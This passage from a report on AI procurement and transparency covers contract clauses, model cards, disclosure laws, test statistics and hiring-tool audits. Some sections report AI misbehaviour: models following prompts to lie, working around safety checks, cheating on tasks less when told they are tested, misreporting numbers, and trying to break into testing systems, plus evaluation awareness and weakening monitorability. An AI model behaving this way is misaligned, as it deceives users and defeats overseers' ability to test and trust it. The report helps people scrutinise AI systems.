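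BSA's objection to the 30-day notice was stronger. Waiting a month to close a security hole would leave the government exposed. BSA proposed that vendors make urgent security fixes first and give notice promptly afterwards, and a buyer would lose little by agreeing to that. It also wanted to exempt routine feature updates and performance improvements, and to let vendors give notice through their ordinary release notes. A buyer would lose more by accepting those proposals. A vendor may sincerely regard a new line in the system prompt as an improvement, as Anthropic presumably did when it told Claude Code to be less wordy.

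### When the vendor doesn't have the answer

Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or as part of a larger software product. The company that signs the contract may know no more about the model's training and tests than the developer's other customers. Vought concedes that what an agency can learn in such cases depends on the "willingness of the actual AI developer" to cooperate.

Procurement lawyers usually solve this with a flow-down clause, which obliges the main contractor to bind its own suppliers to the same duties. The March draft made the contractor responsible for every company whose AI it used. In June GSA tried to match duties to roles, with separate clauses for the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that configures it and the one that delivers the finished product. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes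 and Delmare, 2026) observes that these duties would have reached companies that were not parties to the government's contract.

Contractors replied that they could not deliver this. A reseller is a small customer of a large developer, so the duties would have to "flow up", as BSA put it. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, the big developers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and do not sign assurances for individual contracts. The problem is worse with open-weight models, which anyone can download without dealing with the developer. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called flow-down duties for the developers of these models unworkable.

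These groups would benefit from lighter duties, and price may partly explain why resellers can't get answers from developers. A developer that refuses to answer one reseller might well answer if the whole federal government made answering a condition of sale. But a single agency buying through one reseller doesn't have that bargaining power.

The final text narrows the duty. According to Wiley, contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an AI system that processes government data. Only companies that themselves process, transmit or handle such data count as subcontractors. Nvidia had argued for this approach. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its external affairs chief wrote in a comment that Will quotes.

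What the buyer can learn may therefore depend on whose servers run the model. If the vendor sends every applicant's question to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and seems to be covered by the clause. If the vendor runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the developer never sees the data and appears to owe nothing under the clause. This distinction makes sense for protecting applicants' privacy, but much less for information about the model's tests and limits, which the developer holds in both cases. With an open-weight model, the buyer can at least download the weights and test them.

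The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but it only has to use "best efforts" in vetting its AI subcontractors. It can show compliance through flow-down terms, signed assurances from subcontractors and records of its vetting. A signed assurance is still only a claim from a company one step further from the buyer, and it could give the contractor a reason to stop asking questions.

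Flow-down terms may also not apply to military orders. A 2025 defence law limits the clauses that the Pentagon can require in subcontracts for commercial products to those on a list it has yet to publish. BSA argues that once the list exists, officers who place Pentagon orders through GSA's contracts will be unable to require GSA's flow-down terms unless they are on it. Three Republican senators objected in June that the clause made contractors liable for AI suppliers with no direct tie to the government.

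The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested that GSA negotiate terms once with the leading developers and publish a list of those that accepted. This seems feasible, since GSA negotiated prices directly with several developers in 2025, and it would put the government's full purchasing power behind the request. The Coalition also accepted that a reseller can document its own work, including how it configured the prompt, how it checked document retrieval and what it found when it sampled the answers. Buyers should ask for these records. In the housing case, they would probably be better evidence about the answers applicants received than anything the developer holds.

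### Clauses in Europe, Canada and American cities

European public buyers can use model contract clauses for AI that procurement specialists drafted with the European Commission's support. The latest version, from March 2025, has a full set for systems that EU law classes as high-risk and a lighter set for others. Both are optional. The full set covers documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy, and gives the buyer the right to audit the supplier or have an auditor do so.

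Unlike GSA's clause, it also requires the supplier to help the buyer explain any decision that affects someone, by naming the main factors and the changes in the input that would have led to a different result. This resembles the explanation that the EU's highest court accepted in the Austrian credit case, but here the buyer can demand it on behalf of the people affected. A supplier could do this fairly easily for a scoring program such as Rotterdam's. For a chatbot built on someone else's model, the supplier would have to rerun the question with different details, and the European clauses give the supplier no more power over the developer than an American reseller has.

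Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to secure certain rights before they use software that makes or supports administrative decisions. If a component is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires this. The government must also be able to authorise outsiders to review and audit the component, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

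The power to send in outside experts is rare and valuable. GSA's March draft let the government test the system, but the testing terms did not expressly let it send in a university team or an expert chosen by a union. A Canadian department could do so, but only for specific proceedings, not for routine checks. The Canadian directive binds departments, so a vendor has to allow this access only if the department has put it in the contract. A vendor that rents its model from a developer also can't grant access to a component it does not hold.

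Local governments rarely have the staff to negotiate these clauses. The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly local US agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, offers them free templates, including a vendor agreement and a form called the AI FactSheet. On the form, the vendor describes the system's purpose, training and test data, performance, known bias, update procedure and the conditions in which it works badly. The form takes little effort to use and makes products easier to compare. Buyers can also learn from what a vendor leaves blank, such as the field for test data.

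The answers in a FactSheet are the vendor's own account, so the form is most useful as a list of claims to test. If a vendor writes that its chatbot works badly with long questions, the procurement officer knows to include some in the acceptance test. If the vendor claims 95 percent accuracy, the officer can ask for the questions used to measure it. Attaching the completed form to the contract also makes it easier to hold the vendor to its answers.

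### Whether buyers use their rights

GSA's final clause is too new to have much of a track record. It has been mandatory only since October, GSA planned to add it to its largest set of contracts in November, and contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing ones. It is hard to find clear public examples of other buyers using a contractual right to test an AI product. Buyers may be testing without publicizing it, but they also have reasons not to test. Testing requires staff who know both the service and the software, and a bad result embarrasses the agency that chose the product.

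A New York audit of an older kind of system suggests that a vendor can mostly meet a contract's performance standard even when officers confirm few of its alerts. The city's police use ShotSpotter, a network of microphones whose software identifies possible gunshots and alerts officers. The contract set a 90 percent standard, which the vendor mostly met. That standard mainly counted real shootings that the system had missed, so false alarms hardly affected the result. In June 2024 the city comptroller, who audits city agencies, published a comparison of the alerts with what officers had found on the scene. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, or 13 percent.

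Some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been real shots that left no trace, so the audit does not give the true rate of false alarms. It does show how often an alert led officers to a confirmed shooting, which the vendor's score under the contract had not shown. The comptroller could work this out from the city's own records of police responses, without a right to test the software. A housing office could similarly compare what the chatbot told applicants with the decisions caseworkers later made.

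The result had little effect on the purchase. The comptroller recommended that the police not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, but the police renewed it that December. A clause can give a buyer evidence and the power to end the contract, but the officials who hold that power may like the product. This is one reason unions and journalists may want the evidence too.

### Secrecy promised to vendors

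Contract terms that give the buyer access to a vendor's files can also prevent everyone else from seeing them. GSA's March draft required vendors to supply their documentation "under appropriate confidentiality protections" and committed the government not to disclose confidential material "absent specific legal requirements". The June draft kept the confidentiality protections. These make sense for the vendor, which will more readily share a candid list of weaknesses if its competitors cannot read it.

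An agency's promise to keep a vendor's information confidential does not override the Freedom of Information Act. But it may make a refusal easier, because it puts in writing the assurance of privacy that mattered in *Argus Leader*. If a union then requests the vendor's bias tests, the agency can answer that the law doesn't require their release, partly because it promised the vendor not to release them. The union could still argue that release would cause no foreseeable harm to the vendor's business, but it might have to sue to get a ruling on that argument.

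Requesters still have a better chance of obtaining the results of an agency's own tests, which did not come from the vendor. The March draft classed the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as government data that the government need not disclose. That provision let the government keep the tests from vendors, but it does not create an exemption from public-records law. An agency has a reason to withhold questions it plans to use again, but not the share of answers that were wrong. A union can ask for the error rate, the test date and the version tested without requesting the questions.

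The drafts could also help requesters, because they gave the government ownership of the prompts its staff enter and the answers they receive, along with a right to export them. Once an agency has exported its chatbot's conversations, a journalist can request them. If the agency leaves them on the vendor's servers, *Forsham* is still an obstacle, but the agency's ownership gives the journalist a better argument than the requesters had in that case.

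Buyers can avoid much of the conflict by deciding before they sign what the public may see. The contract could require two versions of each test report, one complete and one for publication, and exempt error rates, the model's name and version, and the system prompt from the confidentiality clause. San José publishes a register of AI systems it has reviewed, and the European model clauses provide for suppliers to help with such registers. A vendor has a reason to accept these terms while it still wants the sale, but after signing it can cite the confidentiality clause and refuse.

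## Model cards and mandatory documentation

Model cards and system cards are the easiest documents to get, because most leading developers publish one or the other with each major model. M-26-04 tells federal agencies to ask for them. Laws in Europe and California now require developers to write additional documents, but outsiders are allowed to read only some of these.

### From two pages to two hundred

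Commercial face-recognition systems were already in use when researchers found that they made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed a one- or two-page record of a model, with nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

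Developers were to break the results down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of them. Mitchell and colleagues explained the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges saw that the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in its factories. Separate scores for women and for Black people can hide a model's failure on Black women in the same way.

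The model card proposal was meant to help people affected by a model as well as engineers, and one stated use was "to pursue remedies". It also let companies keep training techniques secret and allowed for cases where they could not describe their training data. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports concern that cards suited practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

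A current card is a very different document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos is for vetted customers and permits more work in biology and cybersecurity. The card covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, misuse of the model as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. Training data and methods take up less than a page. Tests of political bias, social bias and election-related answers take up about seven pages, compared with about twenty-seven for the model's welfare.

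OpenAI's cards have a similar emphasis. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly thirty pages to how well people can monitor the model. It also has a short section on false statements in cases that users had flagged, which is closer to what a housing applicant would care about.

### What a union, a buyer and an auditor could use

Suppose the vendor of the housing chatbot says it runs on Claude Fable 5.1. The union could start with Anthropic's finding that the model is "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows system prompts that tell it to lie. The office's prompt might, for example, tell the chatbot to assure applicants that the waiting list is moving normally when it isn't. The finding doesn't show that the prompt contains such an instruction, but it gives the union a specific reason to ask for the prompt.

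The procurement officer could use the card to design an acceptance test. The card reports that when the model has no documents to consult, it declines to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The officer should include questions that the office's leaflets don't answer, to see whether the chatbot says it doesn't have the answer. The card also warns that quality varies by language, so an office with many Spanish-speaking applicants should test in Spanish. It gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so the test should include questions about any income limits set since then.

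An auditor should check which configuration Anthropic tested, because some results are for Mythos, while the chatbot runs on Fable. The card reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The housing chatbot has a different prompt, so the auditor cannot assume the same improvement. The card also reports that the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An auditor who plans to rely on that reasoning should also check what the chatbot told applicants.

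All of these findings are unflattering or at least inconvenient for Anthropic. A company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product, so these findings deserve more trust than a favourable score would. But Anthropic chose what to test and ran most of the tests itself, and a reader can't tell what other tests might have shown.

The card cannot describe the vendor's prompt, leaflets or filters, which Anthropic did not write, and it gives no error rate for housing questions. It contains some evidence from real use, mainly from monitoring inside Anthropic. The company found that the model worked around safety checks, or started helper programs with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. This figure is little help in judging a chatbot for housing applicants, and outsiders cannot recalculate it.

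Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced the successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, ten weeks after the 5.1 card. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A city that takes six months to buy a chatbot may receive a different model from the one whose card it read.

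The card for a single model can change too. In June, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, because figures in three sections had been labelled Mythos instead of Fable. Publishing a list of corrections is good practice, but a requester relying on a card should save a dated copy.

### What companies disclose least

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023, compares how much developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and risks; and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted their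 own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. The companies could then respond to their scores.

The companies' average score on the index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, they shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks.

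The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling. Part of the fall may be due to the method, because the researchers changed many indicators in 2025 and more companies declined to write their own reports. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it had one of the highest scores. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

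The rise in 2024 is encouraging for requesters. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports that year, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Companies will apparently disclose a good deal if someone asks precise questions and publishes a comparison of the answers. A group of cities or unions could try the same with vendors.

Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Most publish test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. For someone dealing with a deployed system, the missing information about use probably matters most. A union, for example, would learn more from the kinds of complaints customers make than from how much electricity training used.

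Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing power and other resources. These companies may disclose more because business customers ask for information before they buy, though four companies are too few to establish this.

The index measures whether a company disclosed something, so a company can score a point even if the disclosure is false or describes a bad result. The scores are also becoming outdated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the models they are based on, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. A buyer in late 2026 can use the index as a list of questions, but the scores are not a reliable description of current products.

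### Documents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Developers must keep a technical file that includes the model's training, testing and evaluation results. They have to provide it only on request, to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

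In Spain, a vendor that builds a housing chatbot on a closed model could therefore ask the developer for documentation. An agency that buys the chatbot could not, though it might qualify if it built its own chatbot on the model. Otherwise, it needs a contract that requires the vendor to request the documents and pass on what it is allowed to share. A union has no right to either the documentation or the technical file. It could ask the Commission for the file under the EU's access-to-documents law, but the Commission has a copy only if it has requested one, and would probably withhold it to protect the developer's commercial interests.

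A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its transparency chapter fill in a standard form for each model, keep old versions of the form for ten years, and normally have 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model. The old forms could help an investigator find out what a developer told a vendor about a model that has since been withdrawn. Under the safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. They publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce those risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

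The AI Office could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office has also opened a channel for complaints from the public and another for companies that believe a developer's documentation is inadequate. The second channel gives a vendor some leverage against a developer that ignores its questions.

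It is less certain whether the office can use these powers widely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

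Requesters would benefit most from the documents for high-risk systems, such as tools that score job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits, because these cover the system as well as the model. The supplier will have to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Employers will have to tell workers' representatives before they use such a system at work. These requirements might not apply to the housing chatbot if it only explains eligibility rules to applicants and has no part in deciding who qualifies.

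An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were to start in August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the original demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has delayed them without fixing them. For a union, the delay means more than another year without a right to notice under this law, although the GDPR and Spain's law on workplace algorithms still apply.

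### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, describe how far outside evaluators took part, and separately publish its framework for managing those risks.

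Anyone can read these reports, but they cover little that would interest a housing applicant. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gives thousands of people the wrong income limit would fall far below that threshold. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the nature of what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

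Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's emergency-services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office. SB 53 exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from the state's public-records law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation, so a union that finds a false statement has to persuade the attorney general to act.

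New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The delay makes little difference to the published documents available to New Yorkers, who can already read the reports that developers write for California. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot repeal a state law.

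| Document | Who may see it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical file on a model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU documentation for companies that build on a model | Those companies | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU summary of training content | Everyone | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU instructions for high-risk systems | Deployers | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
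| California report on a new model | Everyone, with redactions | In force since January 2026 |
| California summaries of risk from internal use | The state's emergency-services office | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act documents | The public or the state, depending on the document | Due to start in January 2027 |

### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Fable 5. A rival could learn from these details, but most requesters do not need them. The housing office, for example, needs error rates by language and notice of new versions, which would be of little help to anyone trying to copy the model.

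Security is a better reason for withholding details. A full description of a filter that blocks questions about weapons would help people get around it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential, but they also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". They propose showing the sensitive material to independent auditors, who would publish their conclusions, though the public would then have to trust the auditors. Companies already show confidential files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict terms, which suggests that a safe arrangement is possible.

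Developers may also fear lawsuits over their training data. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, which gives other companies a reason to say little about their sources. Their caution is understandable, but the public has little reason to accept it as grounds for secrecy, because it would let developers with more to hide disclose less.

IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business. However, IBM does not compete to build the most capable model, so it may give away less by describing its methods than OpenAI would.

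### Holding a vendor to what it wrote

A document is most useful when it contains a claim that someone could later prove false. A vendor that writes "performs well in many languages" commits to almost nothing, but an auditor could check a claim that version 2.1 answered 470 of 500 Spanish questions correctly on 3 May.

False statements can have legal consequences. The FTC, for example, challenged Workado's 98 percent claim. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The contract will usually matter more for the chatbot's everyday mistakes. Because the developer wrote the system card, a vendor can reply that it never promised the card was accurate or that the chatbot would behave like the model it describes. A buyer can avoid this dispute by attaching the vendor's own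 FactSheet, with the exact model version, to the contract.

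## Evaluation results

Suppose the housing chatbot's vendor writes in its FactSheet that the chatbot answered 98 percent of test questions correctly. The procurement officer can hold the vendor to that figure but cannot yet check it. To do that, the officer would need:

- the exact version of the model, with the system prompt, leaflets and filters used in the test
- the test questions, word for word
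- the settings, such as the reasoning effort and how much the answers can vary
- the number of questions and of attempts at each
- the scoring method, including how it treats refusals
- the raw outputs, meaning every answer as the chatbot wrote it
- who chose the questions, and whether the vendor ran other tests that it left out

### How a headline score can change

The scoring method alone can change the result substantially. Suppose the vendor asked the chatbot 200 questions, and it answered 147 correctly, got 3 wrong and referred the applicant to a phone line for the other 50. If the vendor leaves out the referrals, the score is 147 out of 150, or 98 percent. If it counts them as failures, the score is 73.5 percent. A referral may be the right response to someone who mentions an appeal, but it is little help to someone who only wants to know the deadline. The officer has to read the answers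 to tell which referrals were reasonable.

Because a chatbot's answers vary, its score depends on how many times the vendor asks each question and how it counts the answers. If the chatbot has an 80 percent chance of getting any question right and the vendor asks each one three times, it will get about 99 percent of the questions right at least once, but only 51 percent right every time. Most applicants ask once, so the relevant figure for them is 80 percent. The number of questions affects how precise the score is. A chatbot that gets 49 out of 50 questions right scores 98 percent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 89 percent. If it gets 980 out of 1,000 right, its true accuracy is probably between 97 and 99 percent.

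Whoever chooses the questions can also raise or lower the score without changing the chatbot. A chatbot that gets 99 percent of simple questions right and 60 percent of complicated ones will score 97 percent if one question in twenty is complicated, and about 80 percent if half are.

Evaluation results can depend on both the model version and the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which two versions of Claude Fable were given a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate fell to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only to 53 percent. Anyone who saw the 7 percent figure without being told about the added line would get much too favourable an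 impression of Fable 5.2. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Outsiders also need information and access that only the developer can provide. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders could check reported results better if they could control the sampling settings, which affect how much answers vary, and knew whether the developer had tested a specially trained variant. To repeat a test after the developer had replaced the model, outsiders would also need continued access to the old one.

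Raw outputs can reveal faults in the scoring, or behaviour that a score leaves out. On a wider set of tasks, an automatic grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating. When peralice skimmed the model's attempts, the flags looked wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. A score would have recorded only that the model failed, but the model had tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

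### What a clean result proves

If the officer runs 300 tests and the chatbot makes no mistakes, the result puts an upper limit on its likely error rate but does not prove that the rate is zero.

Let p be the chance that the chatbot fails on any one case, and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

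(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

With 300 clean tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. If the chatbot handles 100,000 cases a month, the result is compatible with up to about 1,000 wrong answers a month. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot establish that. The officer would need about 30,000 clean tests to lower the bound to ten wrong answers a month. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise it to about 1.6 percent, or 1,600 wrong answers a month.

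The bound assumes that nobody has picked a clean result from several attempts. A chatbot that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing every test in a set of 300. If the vendor runs 20 such sets with new questions each time, it has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one clean set to show the buyer. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication makes such selective disclosure harder.

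Independence can also fail, less obviously, when several tests reword the same question. If the 300 tests are 30 questions, each reworded ten times, the chatbot will probably answer all ten versions of a question from the same leaflet and get them all right or all wrong. The officer then has closer to 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10 percent.

The most serious problem is tests that do not resemble real cases, because the bound applies only to cases like those tested. If all 300 questions are in English, but a tenth of applicants write in Somali and the chatbot gets a fifth of their questions wrong, those errors alone come to 2,000 a month, twice the supposed maximum. Testing more questions in English would not reveal them.

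The best remedy is to draw test questions at random from real conversations, after removing personal details. A random sample may contain few Somali questions, so the officer should also test that group separately. Even if thirty Somali tests produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for Somali speakers would still be about 10 percent. Questions that a caseworker has deliberately made difficult are good for finding faults, but the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary applicants.

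### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to publish some test results. An employer may use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

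The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing the women's rate by that of the most-selected group gives an impact ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. But publishing that ratio would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, so the employer has a reason not to publish it.

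The ratio is easy to misread when some applicants' data is missing. Suppose 20 more people apply in the example and do not state their sex. If all 20 are women and the tool rejects them all, the women's rate falls to 40 out of 120 and their ratio to 0.67. If it advances them all, the ratio rises to 1. Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 83 percent lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where they could calculate bounds in this way, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

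Combining results across jobs can also hide bias. A tool might advance 60 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for warehouse work, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for management. Across both jobs the rates are 40 and 45 percent, a ratio of 0.89, but for management alone the ratio is 0.5. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that a Stanford study found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

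The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit on a company's website may contain little or no data about that company's own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Some have used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, so their audits provide no evidence of how the tool treats people.

If a tool gives scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. But an employer may interview only the top tenth. A tool could place similar shares of men and women above the median and still put very few women in that top tenth.

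Outsiders can't easily repeat the audits either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the audits lacked version numbers or similar information. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. In some audits, the selection rate did not match the applicant numbers in the same table, an error readers could spot only because the auditor had published those numbers.

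### Who publishes, and who checks

Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no covered tool or is ignoring the law.

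In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt summarise the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, a consultancy that performs bias audits itself. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found little wrong, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations. All 32 had published audits, so reviewing them could not reveal employers that had published nothing.

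DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process, most of their calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised to check annual audits and make more use of the city's technical experts, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

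Enforcement may now become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the FTC. The alert advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Under City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. None of these changes gives applicants or unions the data behind an audit.

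The published audits are still useful as leads. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. A union that sees such a ratio on its employer's website has a specific reason to request the number of applicants for each job, the tool's version and the cut-off score.

### Models that notice a test

Even well-chosen tests can mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Many American models can recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Monitoring models in use would help show whether they behave as they did in tests, but that may be getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*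 (2 December 2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

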